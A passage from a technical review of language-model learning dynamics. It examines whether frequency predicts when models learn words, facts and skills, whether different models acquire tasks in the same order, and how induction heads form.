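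The readout also affects when researchers judge a skill to have been learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When He and colleagues passed the same internal vector through the readout from the end of training, "are" was more likely. The vector already contained the information about the plural subject, but the model's readout at step 1,000 did not yet express it.

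To test whether the readout's learning speed causes such delays, they trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the outputs caught up sooner with what the internal vectors contained, and the final loss changed little. An early drop in per-token loss can therefore mark when the readout catches up with something the model had already learned.

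## Whether frequency predicts when something is learned

The quanta hypothesis predicts that models learn common quanta before rare ones. It also makes the stronger prediction that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. On a log-log plot of learning time against frequency, the stronger prediction requires a straight line with a slope of −1, while any downward trend fits the weaker one. In multitask sparse parity, the slope was about −0.8.

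The stronger prediction would follow if every quantum needed the same number of examples. Suppose each needs 1,000. A Pythia model sees about 2 million tokens per step, so it would learn a quantum that helps on one token in 10,000 after 5 steps, and one that helps on one token in 100 million after 50,000 steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* counts only examples in the unique data towards this minimum, which matters for facts that a model sees hundreds of times in nearly the same words.

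### Word frequency and use frequency

The hypothesis concerns what Michaud and colleagues call use frequency, which is how often a quantum helps with prediction. This can be very different from word frequency, which is easy to measure. Suppose a language has 10,000 plural nouns, each making up one token in a million. A quantum for plural endings that helps on all of them has a use frequency of 1 in 100. A model could therefore learn early to expect "ibexes" after "three", although it has hardly ever seen the word. But a common word may depend on several rarer quanta. The small Pythia model, for example, predicts the word "to" in at least two partly separate ways.

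Word frequency is also correlated with other properties. Common words tend to be short, short words tend to have more meanings, and common words are usually easier to predict from the words just before them. Apart from any effect of the number of examples, a model may learn a common word early because it is easy to predict from context, or late because it has many meanings.

### Words

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measured when four models learned 611 words from a standard checklist of children's early vocabulary. The models were GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each model's loss on a word over up to 512 occurrences, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the averages. They counted a word as learned when the curve had fallen halfway from the loss of random guessing to the model's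 lowest loss. Chang and colleagues later applied the same criterion to single tokens.

In the models, the logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its learning time, compared with about 1 percent in children. Adding word length, sentence length, concreteness and word class raised this only to between 92 and 95 percent. Among words of similar frequency, the models learned longer words earlier, perhaps because longer words have fewer meanings, and three of the four models learned words from longer sentences later. GPT-2 and one of the LSTMs also learned nouns and function words, such as "the" and "of", later than verbs and adjectives of similar frequency.

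Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their million single tokens. Frequency explained 76 percent of the variation in learning time, and five other properties together added only 2 percentage points. Frequency was a much weaker predictor of final loss, explaining just 27 percent of the variation, while the token's probability given the four tokens before it explained another 33 percent.

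These percentages measure how closely the points follow a line, regardless of its slope, so they support only the weaker prediction. For the models that read from left to right, a curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, especially among the most common words, and a single power law would not produce that curve.

The halfway criterion itself also produces part of the support for the weaker prediction, because a model can meet it on common words by predicting from word frequencies alone. Models do roughly this early in training. In the text Chang and colleagues generated from their models at step 100, 99.8 percent of the tokens were "the", commas or full stops. For a word that makes up one token in 100,000, predicting from word frequencies alone gives a loss of 16.6 bits, which is worse than random guessing, so the model can't meet the criterion on that word until it uses context.

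Common words would therefore appear to be learned first on this measure even if models learned to use context equally fast for all words. A fairer measure would start from the loss obtained by predicting from word frequencies alone, and record when the model had made half of its remaining improvement.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, suggests that words themselves might be quanta, since their frequencies follow a power law. Frank trained GPT-2 models on transcripts of speech to children, up to 24 million words, and fitted S-shaped curves to the loss on each word. In these curves, the share of a word's improvement that is still to come after D words of training is

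1 / (1 + (D/D₀)^κ)

where D₀ is the midpoint and κ is the steepness. The values of κ clustered around 1. With κ = 1, getting from 10 percent of the improvement to 90 percent takes 81 times as much data. For children, the average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, so the chance that a child says a given word rises from 10 to 90 percent while the child's age increases by only 40 to 50 percent.

When a model learns a word over an 81-fold increase in data, the learning looks gradual rather than all-or-nothing. But Frank averaged the loss over about 50 contexts per word, which could hide many abrupt drops at different times. How steeply the loss falls also doesn't show whether rare words need as many examples as common ones.

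### Sequences of words and word endings

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram such as "of the" can't be more common than a shorter one it contains, such as "of", so frequency predicts that models learn how common single words are before pairs, and pairs before longer sequences. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested this on 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models, and the non-transformer models Mamba and RWKV. Using sentences that were absent from the training data, they compared each checkpoint's predictions for the words with the words' n-gram probabilities in that data.

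In every family, the predictions came closest first to single-word frequencies, then to the probabilities from pairs, triples and longer sequences, in that order. During the single-word phase, three quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to its context. The share later fell but stayed above 50 percent even in the largest models.

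This order fits the weaker prediction, though longer sequences are harder as well as rarer, because the model has to combine more words. The timing fits the stronger prediction less well. The GPT-2, Mamba and RWKV models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step, a quarter as many as Pythia. If each pattern needed a fixed number of examples, they should have taken about four times as many steps as Pythia to reach each phase, but they generally took fewer. Their training text differed from Pythia's, and their settings probably did too, so the comparison is only suggestive. The models' reliance on single-word frequencies also declined as they came to use longer sequences, whereas under the hypothesis models add new quanta to those they already have.

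Word endings are a better place to look for a skill that many words share. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models prompts such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as "books." and "book.". The probability of the correct forms began to rise within the first 100 million tokens, or about 50 steps. It levelled off after 1 to 10 billion tokens, when the correct forms were roughly 30 times as probable as the incorrect ones. The models' internal word vectors settled only after more than 100 billion tokens.

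If how often a skill is used determines when it is learned, a skill that helps with many different words should come early, and this result fits. But Shirin Abkenar and colleagues report the timing without counting how often each ending helps. The earliest part of the rise may also have little to do with grammar, since at step 50 a Pythia model is still learning how common each word is. Prompts where the correct form is the rarer one would help separate these explanations.

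### Comparisons between entities

Frequency can also lead a model to wrong answers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the country mentioned more often gets this question wrong. The strategy still has some value, because the text tends to mention larger countries more often (correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

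Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial sentences that state the right answers. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model's choices were best explained by how often each name had appeared in training, by the order of the names in the question, or by the true values. The models first favoured the more common name, then the name in a particular position, and finally, in some runs, the correct answer.

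The preference for common names peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000, regardless of how many artificial sentences there were. But the models learned the comparison earlier when the data contained more of these sentences. They never learned it when the sentences made up 0.01 percent of the data or less. At 0.1 percent they began to learn it around step 2,500, and at 1 percent within the first 1,000 steps. These times are too rough to estimate a slope from.

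In another experiment, Chan and colleagues kept the artificial sentences at 0.1 percent and changed how often each country appeared. When all countries were about equally common in both the ordinary and the artificial text, the early preference for common names nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison soonest. This is good evidence that how frequencies are distributed affects learning. However, evening out the counts required different passages of ordinary text, which may also have changed the mix of topics.

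The same order appeared in OLMo 2, a family of open models trained on public text. After 9 billion tokens, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, mostly favoured the more common name on 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. When asked which country was larger, this model began to compare correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never did.

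The model may learn this late because it is hard. The training text mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, so a lack of exposure to country names can't explain the delay. To answer correctly, the model must retrieve two areas and compare them. But it is unknown how often ordinary text calls for such comparisons, so the skill itself could still be rare. The difference between the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter models is a clearer problem for the stronger prediction, in which learning time doesn't depend on model size.

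### Facts

The natural way to measure a fact's frequency is to count the passages that mention both halves of it, such as a company and its chief executive. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared estimates of fact frequency with recall at six checkpoints of an OLMo model. The probability that the model recalled a fact rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. This relation appeared early in training and grew stronger.

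Common facts are therefore learned first. But if every fact needed the same number of examples, recall at any checkpoint should jump from near 0 to near 1 at some frequency. A gradual rise suggests that facts differ widely in how many examples they need, although errors in the counts would also smooth a jump.

The best evidence that learning takes a fixed number of examples comes from whole relations, such as the one between companies and their chief executives. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple linear transformation of a model's internal vectors captures such a relation. The score correlated more strongly with the number of times the two halves appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the first half alone (0.66) or the second (0.59). Once the average number of joint appearances for a relation passed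 a threshold, the score was almost perfect at any stage of training. The threshold was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than for the 7-billion one, so the number of examples needed seems to depend on the model as well as the relation.

*LMEnt* (2025) suggests the opposite. It counts how often a fact appears in each interval of 20,000 training steps and checks whether the model learns or forgets it. Among facts that appeared equally often, the model learned the largest share in the last interval, so the same number of examples had more effect late in training. Some of these facts had probably also appeared in earlier intervals, which may have made them easier to learn.

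It is also hard to say when a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that other facts can help a model guess the right answer. For instance, a model might infer from a company's name that its headquarters are in Japan. The study therefore describes recall as a function of how many times the model has seen the fact, rather than looking for a moment of learning.

Forgetting complicates the count further. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training of OLMo models and tracked how the resulting improvement faded. For passages repeated word for word, it extrapolated that the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model would vanish after about 70 to 700 billion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the kind of test. If a fact appears less often than this, the improvement may fade completely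 before the fact appears again. The stronger prediction assumes that examples add up however far apart they are, which can't be right for the rarest facts.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied already trained models that were given further training on documents about particular entities. Recall of facts about common entities improved briefly and then got worse, while recall of facts about rare entities hardly improved at all. In one model trained for 100 passes through the same documents, the loss on the text fell and levelled off, but recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. This repeated training, which updated only a small set of added weights, may not resemble ordinary training. But it does show that a model can have a low loss on documents about a fact and still fail to recall it.

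### Biographies mixed into web text

Experimenters can separate frequency from difficulty by inventing facts of the same kind and choosing how often they appear, which isn't possible by counting facts in natural text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people. Each gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in sentences drawn from a few templates. They mixed the biographies into web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch, then tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

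Gu and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on text that included 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the text, the models recalled almost nothing from them, and accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30 percent. With 1.28 million biographies and 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero at a share of 30 percent and about 80 percent at a share of 40 percent. When they fixed the share and varied the size of the model, accuracy jumped at a particular size, which was larger for smaller shares. They found similar thresholds for a skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. The thresholds also appeared in the loss, so they were not a result of all-or-nothing scoring.

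More training didn't help below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even after the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

#### Why there is a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for limited space. Suppose a model can store M bits of information, and its loss on web text falls as A × M^(−α). One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by about αA × M^(−(α+1)), which shrinks as the model grows. One bit spent on a fact lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency f. Ignoring the small effect of the biographies on the share of web text, the model should store the fact only if

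f > αA × M^(−(α+1))

The rarest fact worth storing therefore has a frequency proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The quanta hypothesis gives the same relation, with the parameter exponent a in place of α, because the number of quanta that fit in a network is proportional to its size.

To test the relation, Gu and colleagues took 10,000 biographies, which made up 1 percent of the training text, and divided them into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. For each model size, they found the most common group on which accuracy was below 80 percent. The frequency of this group fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, compared with a predicted 1.283. Doubling a model's size therefore let it learn facts about 2.2 times rarer, compared with a predicted 2.4 times.

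The agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the exponent is the 1 added to α. Subtracting it leaves 0.152, about half of the 0.283 that Gu and colleagues measured on web text. The same subtraction weakened the test based on the sizes of the QDG groups. The result also doesn't favour discrete skills, because the derivation requires only a smooth power law for web text.

Released models show a similar trend. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, but the slope of this trend differed between families.

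#### What the jump means

The sudden rise in accuracy doesn't show that a model learns each biography suddenly. In most of these experiments, all biographies had the same frequency and similar content, so they became worth storing at nearly the same point. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, the facts in a varied source such as Wikipedia would have many different thresholds, and the overall improvement might look smooth.

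Gu and colleagues found how narrow the transition can be when they removed some of the biographies but kept the total share of biographies in the text the same, so that each remaining one appeared more often. A model with 410 million parameters had learned almost none of the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept half of them, accuracy over the full set rose to 37 percent, and when they kept 56 percent, it was 40 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, accuracy fell back to nearly zero, although each remaining biography appeared only about a tenth less often than when they kept 56 percent. It is hard to explain why the model learned more biographies from a smaller set without some kind of threshold.

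These experiments also come closest to directly measuring the stronger prediction in a language model. Gu and colleagues recorded how many steps the 70-million-parameter model took to reach a given accuracy at different shares, r. The number of steps grew linearly with 1/r between r = 0.4 and the largest share, 0.8, which is only a twofold range of frequencies. Below 0.4 it grew much faster. A power law fitted to shares of 0.3 and above underestimated the steps needed at 0.25 by a factor of nearly 3, and even an exponential curve did so by a factor of more than 2.

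The 1/frequency prediction may therefore hold only when a model has ample spare capacity. This is compatible with the quanta hypothesis, in which a small model lacks the capacity to learn the rarest quanta however long it trains. But it means no single slope can describe all the quanta of a model near its capacity.

### Whether rare patterns need as many examples

When capacity is not the limit, rare patterns may need fewer examples than common ones. In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021) studied words such as "ever" and "any", which are acceptable only in certain contexts. "Nobody has ever been there" is fine, but "Somebody has ever been there" is not. They trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text and examined nine kinds of context that allow such words, including negation, questions and conditionals. The rarest occurred about 10 times per 100,000 sentences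 and the most common 712 times.

The models learned rare contexts from fewer examples than common ones. The more frequent a context was, the more examples of it a model had seen by the time it reached 95 percent of its final accuracy on that context, with a correlation of 0.89.

Weber and colleagues conclude that the models carried over knowledge from contexts they had already learned. In other words, the relevant frequency is that of a shared skill. Together, the nine contexts occur about 1,400 times per 100,000 sentences. If one quantum serves all of them, it is used about 140 times as often as the rarest context occurs, and the model should improve on all nine at about the same time. The number of examples of each context seen by then would be proportional to its frequency, which would by itself produce the correlation. Knowledge of other parts of English could also have helped. In any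 case, a researcher who treated each context as a separate quantum would predict that the model learns the rarest one much later than it does.

The optimizer also reduces the effect of frequency. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple example in which each word k has its own weight w, its own loss of ½w² and a frequency πₖ. Plain gradient descent with step size α multiplies the weight by

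1 − απₖ

at every step. Halving the weight takes about 0.69/(απₖ) steps, so learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. With α = 1, a word with a frequency of 1 in 100 takes 69 steps and a word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 takes about 6,900. If the optimizer uses only the sign of the gradient, the frequency cancels out and both words take equally long.

Kunstner and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the words the model had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. In further experiments, giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent's results, which suggests that their low frequency had limited its progress. These experiments extend to real text what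 the sparse parity results had suggested about Adam.

### Changing the order of the text

Frequency should matter through the examples a model has already seen, so reordering the examples should change what it learns first. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. In one set of runs, they sorted the text by word frequency, starting with passages full of rare words. They used 14 measurements of the weights to divide each run into phases. The models went through the same phases in the same order as models trained on shuffled text, but spent different amounts of time in each.

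This doesn't rule out frequency as the cause of the learning order, because the phases describe overall properties of the weights, such as their size, rather than particular skills. Two models could pass through the same phases while learning different words. Sorting also changed the subject matter, with computer code mostly near the beginning and general web pages near the end. A direct test would compare when the sorted and shuffled runs learned the same words or facts, using counts of how often each word or fact had appeared by each checkpoint.

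### The missing measurement

No study appears to have found a quantum in a language model, measured how often it is used, and then correctly predicted when a model would learn it. The studies of words, facts and comparisons all start from categories people chose. Methods such as QDG derive their groups from the model, but *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that these groups often don't correspond to skills a person can name, which makes them hard to count in the training text.

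Pythia has most of what such a test requires. Biderman and colleagues have counted how often particular terms occur in the text a model has seen by a given checkpoint. To do the same for a quantum, researchers would also need to recognise new tokens that depend on it, for example by comparing the tokens' gradients with those of a QDG group. They could then estimate the quantum's frequency from a large sample of training text, predict when a model will learn it, and check the prediction in runs with other seeds.

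A test with invented facts would be easier, because their frequency is known and their difficulty is nearly constant. The 100 groups of biographies that Gu and colleagues used already span a thousandfold range of frequencies. Recording when each group first passed 80 percent accuracy, in a model large enough to learn them all, would show whether the slope is close to −1.

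## Whether different models acquire tasks in the same order

The quanta hypothesis also predicts that different models learn skills in the same order, which researchers can test without measuring how often each skill is needed. The prediction should hold even for models from different developers, provided that their training texts require the same skills about equally often.

Agreement between models would be only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because difficulty alone can produce a fixed order. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that neural networks learn linear functions before nonlinear ones, and slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Prerequisites can also fix the order. If a model has to be able to translate a word before it can both translate it and put it in capitals, every model will learn the two tasks in that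 order, however often each is needed.

### The implicit curriculum study

The broadest test is *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, by Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and colleagues. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that all models acquire skills in much the same order and learn a combined skill after the skills that make it up.

They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a random string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital and answering a question about a short passage. Another 38 composite tasks chain simple ones together. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into English and reverses the result, giving "olleh". Only exact answers counted as correct. The main analysis treated a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeded 80 percent.

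Emmy Liu and colleagues list nine models in the text: three sizes of OLMo 2, one OLMo 3 model, two models from the LLM360 project and three sizes of Pythia, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. But the main result covers 45 pairs, which requires ten models, and the table behind it includes a tenth, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Several other analyses use nine. The researchers took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia.

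The rank correlations between the orders in which the models learned tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The models learned copying first. They also learned early to make simple changes to strings, answer questions about a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge followed, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late.

The order in which models acquire tasks seems to depend more on size than on family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's order agreed more closely with that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model (0.92) than with that of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (0.72), even though Pythia was trained on different text. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how closely two runs of the same model would agree. The ten seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released could provide this comparison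 for models up to 410 million parameters.

Emmy Liu and colleagues did not measure how often any of the tasks appears in the training text, so they cannot tell whether models learn copying first because it is common, because it is easy, or because other tasks depend on it.

The study also can't show whether the models learned any task abruptly. It states that checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Even 20 billion tokens is about 9,500 steps of Pythia's training, so a score that rose steadily over several thousand steps could look like a jump. Scores are also noisy because many tasks have only 20 test examples. A model with a true accuracy of 70 percent would get at least 16 of 20 right about 24 percent of the time.

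### Tasks that no model learned

A more serious problem is that all the tasks a model never acquired received the same date, just after the end of training. This can produce a high correlation even when the order of learning is random. Suppose two models both fail on the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would be about 0.69 on average, because both put the same 30 tasks last. If they both failed on the same 45 tasks, it would be about 0.86.

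The models usually scored zero throughout training on composite tasks that require writing a word backwards. Small models presumably failed on many of the same tasks, which may be why the small OLMo 2 and Pythia models agreed so well. Calculating correlations only over tasks that both models learned would better test whether they learn tasks in the same order.

### How the threshold changes the order

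The agreement also depends on the criterion for when a model has acquired a task. Emmy Liu and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with relative ones. Under a relative threshold, a model acquires a task at the first checkpoint where it reaches some fraction of its own best score on that task. The table gives the rank correlations across 36 pairs of models.

| Criterion | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
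|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The two kinds of threshold can put the same tasks in different orders. The table gives an invented example, with the accuracy, in percent, of a small and a large model after different amounts of training.

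| Model and task | 20B tokens | 40B | 60B | 80B | 100B | Reaches 50% | Reaches half its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plurals | 30 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 96 | 60B | 60B |
| Small, translation | 5 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 48 | never | 40B |
| Large, plurals | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 98 | 40B | 40B |
| Large, translation | 10 | 30 | 46 | 60 | 90 | 80B | 60B |

With the fixed threshold, both models acquire plurals before translation. With the relative threshold, the small model acquires translation first, because its best translation score is so low that it reaches half of that score early. The order now differs between the models, although their scores have not changed.

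Emmy Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a model can reach a relative threshold without being competent at the task. A model whose best score is 4 percent, for example, reaches half of it at 2 percent. The objection is fair, but it may not explain the whole drop in agreement. A relative threshold assigns an acquisition time even to tasks that a model never does well, so the tasks that the models all fail no longer raise the correlation.

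Comparing the two criteria also helps test whether the tasks are quanta. If a model learned a task all at once, its score would go from near zero to near its best between neighbouring checkpoints, and both thresholds would give the same date. A large gap between the two dates for a task that the model eventually does well would mean that it learned the task gradually or in several stages. Comparing the dates for only those tasks would be easy, and would tell us more about quanta than the average correlation does.

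### Composite tasks and their parts

A composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two parts in 54 of 76 cases (71 percent). If the three tasks emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time. In 19 cases, which Emmy Liu and colleagues call weak inversions, the composite came before one part, and in three strong inversions it came before both. They do not explain how 38 composites give 76 cases.

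The scoring favours the expected order because it counts ties, and composites that a model never learns, as being in that order. A composite also tends to cross the threshold later because it requires two correct operations. If a model gets each operation right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right 64 percent of the time. It would need about 89 percent accuracy on each part to reach 80 percent on the composite. So the composite would come later even if learning the parts did nothing to help the model learn to combine them. Ziming Liu and colleagues ruled out such an explanation in the parity experiments by substituting an equally complex, unrelated task, but the composite language tasks have no such control.

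All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, probably because the simple task asks for the first letter of a sentence while the composites ask for the first letter of a word. A model also may not solve a composite with the skills that the researchers had in mind. One composite asks for the last letter of a reversed word, which is the word's first letter, so a model can answer without reversing anything.

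*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used a larger version of the same collection of tasks with models of 254 million parameters. It kept the 17 tasks on which at least one model reached 80 percent accuracy. Finding the last letter of a reversed word is among them, but reversing a word is not, so any model that reached 80 percent on the first task almost certainly used the shortcut.

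### Whether one skill makes another easier to learn

Prerequisites among skills would conflict with the original derivation of the scaling laws, which treats quanta as independent. A network might have to learn a rare skill before a more common one that depends on it, so frequency alone would no longer determine the order. In the earlier hierarchical parity experiments, however, networks sometimes learned a child task before its parent if the child was much more common, which showed that the dependence need not be strict.

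The best way to find out whether skill A helps a model learn skill B is to change the training. As Emmy Liu and colleagues recount, Mayee Chen and others defined B as dependent on A in 2023 if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. But Chen and others studied models that had already finished their general training.

Cheng and colleagues did something similar from the start of training. They trained one model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of English. It reached 80 percent average accuracy on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model without this preparation. Its final accuracy was 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the unprepared model. Preparation on nested brackets gave a smaller improvement (80.3 percent), and preparation on sorting and similar procedures gave none (76.8 percent).

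Something the model learned from logic apparently made several language tasks easier, which is hard to reconcile with the skills being fully independent. But the experiment doesn't show what the model carried over, and it included only one full run for each kind of preparation.

The order in which the models learned the tasks also changed somewhat. Rank correlations between the four models ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, each based on only 10 to 15 tasks. Since all four models learned English from the same text, differences in how often each skill appeared can't explain why the orders differed. The different preparation may have changed which tasks were easiest to learn next, but with single runs and so few tasks, chance is also a plausible explanation.

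Models could also learn the same tasks in the same order but use different internal parts to perform them. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* reports that transformers trained on an unbalanced mixture of tasks formed separate circuits for the tasks, while those trained on a balanced mixture used a shared pathway. Similar behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that two models have the same quanta.

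### Predicting one task's progress from others

Emmy Liu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. If two tasks use similar computations, accuracy on both should rise at similar times. To represent a task, they gave the model prompts containing examples of it, recorded the activations just before the answer, and averaged them over the prompts the model answered correctly. This average is called a function vector.

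They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. As a simplified example, suppose the hidden task is to write plurals in capitals, and the two most similar tasks get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model's accuracy on those tasks is 50 and 70 percent at some checkpoint, the prediction is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 percent. The actual method, kernel ridge regression, calculates the weights from the similarities among all the vectors.

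The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the predictions missed by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English in capital letters, but only 0.51 for translating English into French in capital letters. These figures cover 26 composite tasks, because the researchers left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly those involving reversal.

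R² here is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores errors in the predicted curve's overall height. Most learning curves rise, and two rising curves are usually correlated. The average of all the other curves would be a useful baseline, but the study does not report one. The method also fills in a missing curve from scores at the same checkpoints, so it can't forecast when a model will learn something.

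When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. The curves of composite tasks thus resemble one another in ways that the curves of their parts don't capture. Many composites may depend on a shared skill for carrying out two operations in a row. That skill would be a reasonable candidate for a quantum, but the curves could also be alike because composites are harder.

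### The order of grammar

Earlier studies had found that models learn grammar in a common order. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. They ranked the 67 tests by each model's accuracy and measured the correlation between the models' rankings. For two GPT-2 models of different sizes, the correlation was above 0.9 at the same overall performance. As one model trained, its correlation with a fixed checkpoint of the other rose until their average scores matched, then fell. A model's average score was therefore a good guide to which kinds of grammar it had learned.

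The shared order must come partly from how neural networks learn. Differences in test difficulty would make any two models look alike, but Choshen and colleagues found that 5-gram models, which predict a word by counting what has followed the previous four, did not match the networks the way the networks matched each other. This held even when the training text was the same and the average scores were equal, so the frequencies in the text don't fully determine the order either.

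Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, used 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, enough to examine the early steps closely. They measured how much the model's predictions differ between two kinds of sentence, which avoids the need for accuracy thresholds. For example, "to the" can follow either "gave" or "went", but it introduces a recipient after "gave" and a place after "went".

In all three seeds, the model began to distinguish verbs that take an object from those that don't before step 100. It began to separate classes such as "give" and "go" after step 100, and to recognise relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" around step 1,000 or later. It learned relative clauses at different times for different verbs, at a median of step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

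Differences between verb classes appeared before or at the same time as differences between verbs of the same class, which fits the idea of a skill shared by many words. Jian and Manning describe the onsets as abrupt, but predictions for the "give" and "go" classes, already distinct at step 300, kept moving apart until step 3,000. They acknowledge that their results don't separate the effects of complexity and frequency.

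Models' internal features show signs of a similar progression. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features at a few checkpoints of two 1-billion-parameter models, one from Pythia and one from OLMo. In both, early features mostly responded to word endings and irregular plurals, and later ones to more abstract grammar, though OLMo seemed to keep more of the early kind. The comparison used the features with the most influence on certain grammar tests, so it may not describe the models' features in general.

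### The same fact in different tests

The order of learning can also depend on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested when, during training, a model could retrieve the same facts in six formats. The model became competent at completing a sentence or filling in a blank by step 70,000, at answering open questions by step 85,000 and at ordinary multiple choice by step 99,000. It did not become competent at multiple-choice questions with a negation until step 868,000, and it learned to judge whether a statement was true even later.

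Learning the format explains only part of this delay. The study examined 1,031 cases in which the model had first retrieved a fact in one format and was then tested on it in another. By the time it would be expected to manage the new format too, the model succeeded in 72 percent of multiple-choice cases but only 32 percent of sentence-completion cases. If each fact were a single quantum that the model could use for any question, both rates should have been close to 100 percent.

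## When and how abruptly induction heads form

Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a single quantum. They follow one simple rule, continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. Researchers understand the mechanism well in small models, and the heads form early and quickly enough to visibly affect the average loss. Few other skills have all these properties. QDG offers little evidence about induction heads because Michaud and colleagues filtered out many copying tokens.

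### The two-layer circuit

Suppose a text reads "Anna Kovacs phoned and later Anna", with each word a single token, and the model has to predict the next word. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "Kovacs" then contains a record that the preceding token was "Anna".
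2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Anna", with these records. The record at "Kovacs" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "Kovacs" as the next word.

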